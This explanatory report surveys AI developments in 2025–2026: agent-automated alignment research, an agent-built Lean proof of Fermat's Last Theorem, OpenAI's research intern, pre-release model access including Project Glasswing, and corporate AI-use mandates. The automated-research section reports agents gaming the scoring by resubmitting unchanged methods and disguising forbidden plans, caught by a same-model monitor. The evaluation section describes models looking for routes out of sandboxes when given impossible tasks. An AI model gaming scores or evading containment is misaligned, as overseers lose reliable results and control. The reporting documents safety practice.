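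| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then looked for ways to retrain a small open-weight model. An agent would choose a method, write a short paper explaining it and submit the code to a monitor, also Opus 4.8. If the monitor approved, the agent could train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result and posted it where the other agents could read and build on it. The agents continued this process for up to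 48 hours.

They could not use benchmark questions as training data or copy answers from a stronger model. The scoring program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (new result − old result) / (1 − old result)

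A model whose score rises from 0.6 to 0.7 has achieved a quarter of the possible improvement. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. If the shares are 0.6, 0.6 and 0, the ordinary average is 0.4 but the geometric mean is 0, so an agent could not succeed by improving two scores and ignoring the third.

The agents improved on the original model for all ten failures, including on a benchmark they had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Both are good signs that the agents had changed the models' behaviour and not just their test scores. But when Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so the broader gains depended heavily on people having chosen a varied set of benchmarks.

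For comparison, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They all had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, with an average of two and a half years, and each could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers submitted an idea once and could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which favours lucky results. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. The experiment is evidence that agents can try far more ideas than people, but weaker evidence that their ideas are better.

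Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results. Chen and colleagues concluded that the agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers, but the agents got plenty of indirect guidance from the papers they read. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were variations on one approach from the literature.

The monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, while some tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Chen and colleagues excluded all of them from the reported winners. The true number could be higher, because the check depended on Opus 4.8 catching other copies of itself.

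In a further experiment, closer to Anthropic's own products, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of the somewhat stronger Opus 4.8. It could only create training data, not invent training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used roughly 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, so its solution may do less well on problems the audit doesn't cover.

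Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive long training on other tasks, and their agents can't work on a failure that nobody has learned to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research involve such failures. Automated research could then look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. A developer would then wrongly believe it had made its next model safe.

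### The team that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem

Mathematical proof largely avoids that problem, because a computer can check every step. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents began translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Andrew Wiles first proved the theorem in the 1990s, showing that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Mathematicians had been working on a Lean version since 2024 and expected it to take years.

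Anthropic announced in September that the agents had finished in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 30,300 intermediate theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500. They ran on an internal research model that Anthropic described as roughly comparable to Fable 5.1, which went on sale a few weeks after the run began.

Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, credits to Tianyi Peng, Shuze Chen, Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha. Prove2Me keeps a map of the theorems and their dependencies. Agents can work in parallel, each using the map to pick a theorem that is ready to prove without having to remember the whole project. Plain-language descriptions of each theorem help agents find and reuse finished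 work. The 11 days appear to cover only this run, although the failed attempts supplied about 7% of the proof's substantive lines.

Peng, who is also an Anthropic researcher, occasionally told the agents what to work on next. One instruction was to get Mazur's theorem "done soon". According to Anthropic's technical write-up, people wrote no mathematics, and no Lean except the single line stating the goal. People still contributed a lot. They chose the goal, built the platform and had already found the proof, since the agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument. A mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job said in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

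A better way of sharing work turned a failing team of agents into a successful one. Chen and colleagues saw a hint of the same effect when they stopped their agents from reading each other's results. On sycophancy, the share of possible improvement the agents achieved fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though they ran each version only once. AI research would be harder to organise this way because experimental results are rarely as definite as Lean's check of a proof.

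### Did OpenAI get its research intern?

In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company expected to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*).

OpenAI declared on 6 September 2026 that it had met its first goal, an AI research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and measured the result, so its announcement is not an independent finding.

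The evidence supports describing the system as a capable assistant that needs supervision. Between January and July, agents' success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and the definition includes longer tasks than these. Real interns need help too, so this is consistent with the claim, but "intern" should not be taken to mean a system that can take an assignment and come back days later with a finished result. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the cases where the outcome was uncertain.

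OpenAI divided the agents' work into deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, the largest category was writing code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. This measure probably understates any planning the agents did, because a decision takes fewer words than a program. However, OpenAI stated that people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

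Some press coverage made the change sound larger than OpenAI had reported. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote that agents produced more than three days of research output for each day that people worked. OpenAI's figure, 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counts the time agents spend running, whether or not they produce anything useful. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* more accurately said the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Kahn also wrote that several teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems. OpenAI reported falling attendance at several teams' sessions, but only one team had stopped holding them.

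## Who outside the company uses a model before release?

People outside the company sometimes use a model before its release. Businesses build products on it, volunteers try it out, and safety researchers and government scientists test it. In 2026, security teams also began using unreleased models to fix their software before attackers could get similar ones. The developer nearly always decides who gets access, but the terms vary widely between these groups.

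### Product partners

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it named six organisations that had already built something with the model: Duolingo, Stripe, Morgan Stanley, Khan Academy, the government of Iceland and Be My Eyes. Be My Eyes, whose app describes the surroundings to blind people, was the only partner that could use GPT-4's ability to read images. Duolingo and Khan Academy announced GPT-4 features on launch day. The partnerships gave OpenAI working products to show and early experience of how the model performed on real tasks.

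Microsoft had much wider access. It disclosed on the day GPT-4 launched that its new Bing search engine had been running on an early version of the model for five weeks. Some members of the public had therefore used GPT-4 before they knew it existed, so outsiders went without it for less than the seven months between its training and launch.

Anthropic tested the first Claude with Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo for several months before its launch in March 2023. Quora put the model into its chatbot app, Poe, so some ordinary users had access to it before the official release.

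Product partners normally sign a commercial contract, which is rarely public, and agree to keep the model secret until launch. They receive the model with whatever safeguards the developer has finished. Bing's safeguards did not stop the chatbot from insulting and threatening people in long conversations, so Microsoft limited their length.

### Feedback testers

Google gave Bard to "trusted testers" on 6 February 2023 and planned to combine their comments with its internal testing. It opened Bard to the public, through a waiting list, on 21 March. In December 2023 it announced Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, and offered it first to selected customers, developers, partners and safety experts. The public got it two months later. Google also collected feedback from early testers before it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a slower reasoning mode, to subscribers, according to Engadget's *Google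 rolls out its most powerful Gemini model yet*.

Early access sometimes means a new way to use a model that is already on sale. Tarre (2026), in *Google expands Gemini Deep Think for research, APIs*, reported that researchers and businesses could apply to use an upgraded Deep Think through Google's developer interface, which subscribers to the Gemini app already had in the app.

In June 2026 Google invited the public to apply for a limited number of places in its Gemini App Trusted Tester Program. Android Authority reported that Google asked applicants about their jobs and their experience with rival assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Google did not say how many people it would accept. Members try unreleased features in closed tests, according to Jetstream's *Applications Open* (2026). Google gets opinions from people who can compare its app with competitors' apps, but keen volunteers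 are probably no more typical of customers than its own staff.

Google has used the term "trusted tester" both for safety experts and for enthusiasts who filled in a form. Trusted testers' access to a model is therefore not evidence that anyone outside Google examined its safety.

### Safety evaluators and government institutes

Evaluators look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and often need a model with fewer safeguards than customers will get. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for risks from hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of human control. Anthropic used their results in its own risk assessment.

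Confidentiality agreements can limit what evaluators publish. METR tested GPT-5 under such an agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. This requirement, which METR disclosed, is a reason to read the report with some caution.

After models reached real computer systems during outside evaluations, Anthropic has also, since August 2026, asked anyone testing its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to follow a list of practices. By default, the test should run in a sandbox with no internet access. Before starting, evaluators should have the model try to break out of the sandbox under close supervision. They should also confirm that the test can be solved, because a model given an impossible task tends to look for other routes. The prompt should state what the model may access, and a monitor should end the run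 if the model goes beyond that.

Governments get access mostly by agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US government's testing institute in 2024. The Trump administration later extended the programme to Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft, according to Rozen and Godoy's Reuters summary, *Factbox-What we know about US stress tests*. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* promises the UK's AI Security Institute "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models.

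Evaluators often get very little time. miclchen used an AI model to help collect the published figures and spot-checked them. Some figures cover days of access and others days of testing, so small differences in this selection mean little.

| Model | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week |
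| o3 (April 2025) | METR | 15 days or three weeks, depending on the source |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Four weeks, with three weeks of testing |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

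The European Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days of testing appropriate for most serious risks. GPT-5 is the only model known to have come close. METR received its first version of the model on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 business days before the release, but had to share preliminary results on 1 August. GPT-4o's outside testers may have had longer. They started about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024, but individual testers' access times are not public.

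Apollo Research got its first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before release, and decided not to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments would have taken too long. Anthropic's staff were soon using that model more than any other. Evaluators may also receive an earlier version than the one customers get, so even a thorough test can miss a problem that later training introduces.

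### Why did Anthropic offer Mythos Preview only to defenders?

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that a group of companies would use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Mythos Preview also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of a machine. Maintainers had patched the OpenBSD, video software and Linux flaws before Anthropic described them.

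The model's skill at hacking came from its general ability to write code and reason about it, so Anthropic could not easily have removed that skill while keeping the general ability. Filtering requests is also difficult, because a defender looking for a flaw may type exactly what an attacker would. In April Anthropic planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before offering Mythos-class models widely.

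Anthropic named 11 partners. Three run large cloud services (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), four make hardware (NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom and Apple) and two sell security products (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The other two are the Linux Foundation and a bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by the time it was announced. So for much of the 42 days between first staff use and the announcement, organisations outside Anthropic were using the model while it was still secret from the public.

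The terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity, so JPMorganChase, for example, could not use it to write a trading program. Partners could search their own and open-source code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, secure the devices on their networks and carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a system to find its weak points.

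Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million per participant if divided equally. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) and $125 per million output tokens. Credits cost a developer less than their face value because the price includes its profit margin. Anthropic also committed $4 million in cash donations to open-source organisations.

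In return, partners agreed to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. Anthropic also gained a lot of publicity and experience it could use to design safeguards.

In *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the education company DeepLearning.AI compared the model's launch with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. It wrote that the launch had "elements of a publicity stunt" but acknowledged that the caution might be justified.

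### What did Project Glasswing achieve?

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). About 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and judged that the model raised false alarms less often than human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

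Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. This part of the work has better figures, because outside security firms checked most of the sample:

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |

Most of the flaws the model reported were real, but it often overrated how dangerous they were. Maintainers patched flaws far more slowly than the model found them. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic acknowledged that it was adding to the load on already overworked maintainers.

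Schneier, a security expert, called the project a "fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures without seeing the details. Anthropic's reason for withholding them is that a published flaw is dangerous until users have installed the fix. This is a good reason to withhold details of individual bugs, but a less convincing defence of totals that nobody else can check.

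Schneier also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, and Anthropic accepted that public models could find large numbers of them. But the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. This is good evidence that it was better at exploiting flaws, even if it was no better at finding them.

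About five months after the launch, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared Anthropic's claims with its public list of findings. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he counted 202 findings marked as fixed out of 26,153, or 0.8%. That percentage is a harsh measure, because most of the 26,153 had not yet reached a maintainer. The total also seems to come from Anthropic's open-source scan and to leave out the partners' repairs to their own code. Even among the findings that had reached maintainers, fewer than one in ten were marked as fixed.

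Garrity's figures on severity are more damaging. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. He also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws and its list only 202. In 18 cases, somebody had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. He doubted the company's claim that about 91% of its findings were real, because the list contained more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. That comparison is weak, since withdrawing a report takes much less time than repairing software, and most of the reports were still open.

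Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing on 2 June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They are in more than 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

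Ten days later the US government overruled Anthropic's choice of users with an export-control directive that suspended access to Mythos 5. When access returned, it was initially for a set of US organisations that the government had approved, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. A foreign hospital or power company that plans its defences around such a model has to account for the risk that the US government will cut off its access.

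In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger verification programme that security teams can apply to join, with three levels of access. Mythos 5.2, the current model, costs vetted users $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the price set for Mythos Preview. By default, Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to check for misuse.

### Gemini 4 Carbon and Google's Fairwind Program

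Google started a similar scheme, the Fairwind Program, on 2 September 2026. Flynn (2026), a Google vice president, announced it in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. The program has more than 650 partners and gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms. It began by offering Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a specialised security model, and CodeMender, an agent that finds flaws and writes fixes for them. Flynn argued that early access gives defenders an "adaptation window" before attackers can use the same abilities.

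Applicants to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* go through a background check. The program's page says that members may give access only to their internal security teams, must use strong authentication and keep track of who uses the model, and may not share or resell it. Members can use the model for work that would look suspicious elsewhere, such as analysing malware or simulating an attack, if the purpose is defence or academic research.

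On 28 October Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon and released it to a small group of these defenders. The same day, Carbon took first place on a public index of model ability with a score of 59, although Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) noted that the public could not yet use it. Constantin's *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (2026) reported scores of 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra. Although the lead was small, Google got the publicity of a launch without having to serve the public, and customers comparing the top models that week were looking at one they could not buy.

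Google's teams had already used Carbon in their work and had seen it run for days on long engineering tasks. The Chrome team found it more than ten times better at writing high-quality patches than a large model from another developer, which Google did not name.

*Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model's release to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November. Defenders therefore had a 13-day head start, compared with the nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5. If patching takes as long as it did in Anthropic's project, a team that found a serious flaw on its first day with Carbon would have fixed it only just before the wider release. The short wait makes more sense as extra time for testing safeguards, which is how *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Claims Strong Cybersecurity Benchmarks* (Free Press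 Journal, 2026) described it. The previous model, Gemini 4 Argon, had also gone to selected users first, and *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Cornelißen, 2026) dates its wider release to 13 October, about two weeks later.

### Is it fair to choose who gets a model first?

Selective access gives some firms a tool that their competitors can't buy. JPMorganChase could check its systems with a better model than most other banks had. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, could learn what the new models do and adapt before smaller rivals. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and Amazon and Google are also large investors in the company. Their software runs much of the internet, and nothing suggests that Anthropic picked them for their business ties, but a developer has a conflict of interest when it chooses among its own business partners.

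Supporters of the practice call it differential access. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* argues that developers should shape access to powerful hacking abilities so that defenders benefit more than attackers. It warns that hospitals and utilities may otherwise fall behind because they lack money and expertise. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. On that view, waiting to give everyone the model at once would have left the flaws in place for attackers to find.

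This reply works best for shared software. When Apple or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including competitors who never had the model. It works less well for a bank's private systems, and it does not address the complaint about security vendors, who benefit commercially from early experience with the model even if they use it only for defence. Admitting rival firms on the same published conditions would reduce that advantage without giving the model to attackers. Anthropic's October programme, which takes applications, is closer to this than its original partner list was.

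The size of the advantage also depends on how far the model is ahead of others. If Schneier is right that other models were as good at finding flaws, the partners gained little over their competitors, and the head start helped defenders little. A head start also helps only those who can use it. A large company can assign engineers to hundreds of new bug reports, but the volunteers who asked Anthropic to slow down could not keep up with the flaws it had already found for them.

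## Which companies require their staff to use AI?

AI companies' employees sometimes have less choice about using AI than outsiders who get a model early, who have usually asked for it or agreed to it. Microsoft told managers in June 2025 to consider AI use when evaluating staff, Meta added results achieved with AI to its performance reviews for 2026, and Amazon set a target for weekly AI use. During 2026, all three told engineers that heavy use was not the goal, after some had begun running AI on pointless tasks to look good. No known rule required anyone to use an unreleased model, although Meta encouraged staff to try an unreleased agent.

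A company can encourage AI use, track it with dashboards and targets, or count it in performance reviews. The table lists the strongest measure each company is known to use.

| Company | Strongest known measure | Whom it covered | Stated consequence of not complying | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Managers weigh AI use when judging performance (June 2025) | Staff under managers who received the email | None specified | Spending limits for engineers (2026) |
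| Meta | "AI-driven impact" counts in reviews (announced November 2025) | All employees | Ratings and bonuses partly depended on it | Usage no longer counts for engineers (September 2026) |
| Amazon | More than 80% of developers to use AI each week | Developers | None specified | Still uses the metrics, but calls them "deeply flawed" (October 2026) |
| Google | Tracks hours gained through AI (2025) | Engineers | Not established | Not established |
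| OpenAI | Reported push for heavy use (March 2026) | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Anthropic | Voluntary use of Claude Code (from late 2024) | Engineers | None known | Not established |
| xAI | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

### Microsoft

Julia Liuson, who ran Microsoft's developer tools division, wrote to managers that using AI was "no longer optional" and should be part of their "holistic reflections on an individual's performance and impact". HR Grapevine (2025), summarising a Business Insider report, added that Microsoft was considering a formal metric for the next fiscal year. Liuson's wording left managers to decide how much AI use was enough.

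Davis (2025) reported in *‘No Longer Optional’* that, under the rule, Microsoft managers were to count the use of competitors' tools as well as the company's own. An engineer could presumably comply by using commercially available tools, so the email is not evidence that staff were trying out unreleased models.

By January 2026 Microsoft also had an internal dashboard showing who used the most tokens. Gergely Orosz reported in *The Pulse* that the top five included some of the company's most senior engineers, although people at that level had generally written little code before. The top 20 included vice-presidents who spent most of the day in meetings. Token counts alone don't show whether AI had given these people time to build things again or they were wasting tokens.

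A less senior engineer told Orosz about wasting tokens to avoid being seen as someone who "uses too little AI". The engineer asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered, had it prototype features nobody planned to build, and used an agent for jobs that were faster by hand. One anonymous account doesn't show how common this was. But the engineer was new and worried about job security, which suggests that a dashboard can change behaviour without any formal penalty.

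Microsoft later limited how much its engineers could spend on AI tools. 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* called Microsoft one of the last major companies to rein in such spending. "Tokenmaxxing" is the industry's term for using as many tokens as possible. It is unclear whether Liuson's instruction to managers still applies.

### Meta

Meta first used games and badges to encourage staff to use AI. In 2025 it tracked AI use on dashboards and set adoption targets for some teams while only encouraging others to experiment, according to Business Insider's *Meta is monitoring how much employees use AI*, which was based on accounts from four current employees.

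In November 2025 Janelle Gale, Meta's head of people, told all staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" from 2026. HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025) reported that Meta would reward exceptional results by individuals or teams. The change did not affect 2025 reviews, but The Daily Star's *Meta to measure employee performance by 'AI impact'* (2025) reported that Meta was already encouraging staff to mention their AI achievements in self-assessments. In January 2026 leaders told a company meeting that ratings and bonuses would depend more closely on evidence of AI-driven output, according to HR Grapevine's *Meta links employee AI usage to performance reviews & rewards* (2026).

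Gale's memo was about results, but Meta also began requiring engineers to use AI in their work. Its performance system recorded their token use and AI-assisted coding among hundreds of other measures. These details come from 龙's *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. Some engineers concluded that using more tokens would earn them a better rating.

A Meta employee built the best-known ranking, an unofficial leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude. It covered more than 85,000 staff and listed the 250 heaviest users, giving them titles such as "Token Legend". Over 30 days in spring 2026 it recorded 60.2 trillion tokens, or about 700 million per employee. The heaviest user accounted for 281 billion, about 400 times the average. That is more than 100,000 tokens a second, day and night, so no person could have checked most of what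 that user's agents did.

Nobody outside Meta knows what it paid, and estimates vary widely. Orosz put the total at $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, and perhaps a little over $100 million with a large customer's discount. 虎嗅网's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), a Chinese article on usage rankings, priced the heaviest user's tokens at $1.4 million, using a rate of $5 per million tokens. At that rate the total would be about $300 million.

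Claudeonomics closed two days after the press reported on it. According to Fortune (2026), the reason given in its notice was that its data had been shared outside the company, and Meta said the employee had taken it down without being asked. Meta kept a separate official dashboard for software engineers.

By June, cost had become a bigger concern than adoption. Meta told about 6,000 employees that its internal AI use would cost billions of dollars in 2026, and planned budgets and quotas for 2027. *Meta从“催着用AI”变“管着用AI”，扎克伯格承认犯错* (张) also reported that Meta wanted staff to move from Claude to MetaCode, its own coding assistant. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) listed Meta, Uber and AT&T among companies that cap employees' AI use.

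On 1 September two Meta executives, Maher Saba and Santosh Janardhan, told engineers in a memo that the company would judge their impact by the quality and speed of their work and the difficulty of the problems they took on, not by token counts or adoption dashboards. AI agents were already helping with 93% of code changes, according to the memo, so Meta had little left to gain by pushing adoption. Under new review guidance, results "can be supported by AI or other means", according to Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*, which cites WIRED. Some staff told WIRED they were relieved.

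Meta laid off nearly 8,000 people in May, about a tenth of its workforce, and 26 employees have sued, alleging that it considered token use and AI activity in choosing whom to dismiss. They say that Meta kept measuring this while people were on sick or maternity leave, which lowered their scores, 虎嗅网 reported. If the allegations are correct, people could lose their jobs for low usage, a harsher consequence than any in Gale's memo.

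### Amazon

Amazon's best-known memo on AI tools restricted which ones engineers could use but did not require them to use any. In November 2025, four months after releasing its coding tool Kiro, Amazon told engineers it would keep supporting the outside tools they already had but did not plan to add more. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) quoted the memo as saying that staff feedback would help improve Amazon's products. Kiro was already available to customers, so the memo was not a rule about unreleased tools either.

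Tangermann reports in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* that staff kept asking for alternatives, and that Amazon eventually gave them access to Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

Amazon employees had less influence over how the company measured them. Besides setting a target for weekly use, Amazon scored employees on their activity in Kiro through an internal ranking called KiroRank, and some had agents do meaningless tasks to improve their scores. The Miami Herald reported that costs rose without any gain in business value. Amazon had closed the ranking by June 2026, saying it was a test version that nobody had formally approved.

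Amazon had told staff that token use would not affect their reviews. Fortune (2026) reported that several employees still told the Financial Times they feared managers were watching it. An Amazon engineer named Dina told The Guardian that Kiro often produced faulty code and that using it felt like "trying to AI my way out of a problem that AI caused", but managers told her to go faster. Amazon laid her off a few days after the interview, though nothing suggests the two were connected. A colleague with more than ten years at the company found AI useful in about one in three attempts.

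In a memo to its engineers published on 27 October 2026, Amazon called measures such as token use, tool adoption and the number of code changes "deeply flawed". Amazon kept using them, and Tilo (2026) reported in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* that the company considered them appropriate, with care, for thinking about engineers' careers and their organisation's performance. The memo did not settle whether they count in formal reviews or promotions.

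Amazon told managers to find out why the 10% of teams using AI least used it less than others, and to check that the 10% using it most were delivering more. It also adopted a measure called normalised deployments, which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. This measure is harder to inflate than a token count only if Amazon can tell which code is useful.

### Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

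Much less is known about the other four companies. Business Insider reported that Google measured how many extra hours of productivity its engineers gained from AI. Google could have done this without requiring them to use the tools.

Gizmodo cites a March 2026 New York Times column that named OpenAI and Meta as workplaces trying to maximise staff use of AI. The Codex team says almost all of OpenAI's engineers use Codex, but that doesn't show whether anyone required them to.

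Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says its use spread voluntarily at Anthropic. But pressure to use AI can also come from colleagues, one of whom rejected code that Cherny had written by hand. It is unclear whether Anthropic or xAI has a written requirement.

### Do mandates make staff more productive?

Management's strongest argument for requiring AI use is that people tend to stick with methods they know. One person quoted by Fortune said most people won't try something new without an incentive. When they start learning a tool, they can see the effort it takes but can't be sure it will help. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told a conference about an engineer who spent as much on tokens in a year as he earned and was five to ten times as productive. Bosworth thought the spending was a bargain and saw no need to limit it.

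By April 2026, Bosworth was warning staff that nobody should use AI for its own sake and that token use didn't measure impact. Fortune connected the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working once people treat it as a target. Engineers at Meta told Orosz that people near the top of the Claudeonomics ranking produced throwaway work, and that careless AI-written code seemed to have caused some service failures. Their accounts are anonymous and don't establish how much damage the ranking did, but anyone could see the waste in the stored prompts.

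Amazon replied that its usage measures have correlated well with the outputs that matter, and that teams using AI most are delivering more while others fall behind. The correlation may be real, but Tilo's account of the memo gives no figures to support it, and a correlation wouldn't show that AI caused the extra output. Good engineers may adopt AI sooner and would have delivered more anyway. Teams whose work suits AI would also use it more, and a mandate can't give other teams the same benefit.

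Shopify, an online-shopping company that doesn't train frontier models, used a ranking more successfully. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asked the heaviest users what they were doing, which made it embarrassing to fake usage. Shopify later renamed its leaderboard a usage dashboard to discourage competition. Its experience suggests that counting tokens can help a company find interesting work if someone looks at the work itself. Token counts were a poor substitute for judgement at Meta and Amazon, which have far more engineers to review.

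Rising prices also forced companies that had treated every extra token as a sign of progress to ask what those tokens were worth. The Star's *Tech workers maxed out their AI use* (2026) reported that Anthropic's newest model, Fable, cost twice as much as its previous one, Opus.

One long-serving Meta engineer suspected that the aim of encouraging even wasteful AI use was to create more records of people working with AI, which Meta could use to train its next coding model. This is speculation, and it fits badly with Meta's statement that the leaderboard was an employee's own project. But Meta does want such data. 张 reported that Meta had assigned engineers to generate training data for MetaCode by having MetaCode solve programming problems repeatedly. Meta also recorded US employees' mouse clicks, keystrokes and screens to train AI. After more than 1,600 staff signed a petition against the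 recording programme, Meta reduced it slightly and later paused it.

### Can employees refuse an unreleased tool?

Most of this pressure concerned tools that outsiders could also use. Meta gave its staff its own models as well as tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Information's report, which Parekh quotes in *AI*. An engineer who distrusted one tool could generally choose another and still meet the requirement. With MetaCode, Meta came closer to pressing staff to use an internal tool, but it said it would keep access to outside models.

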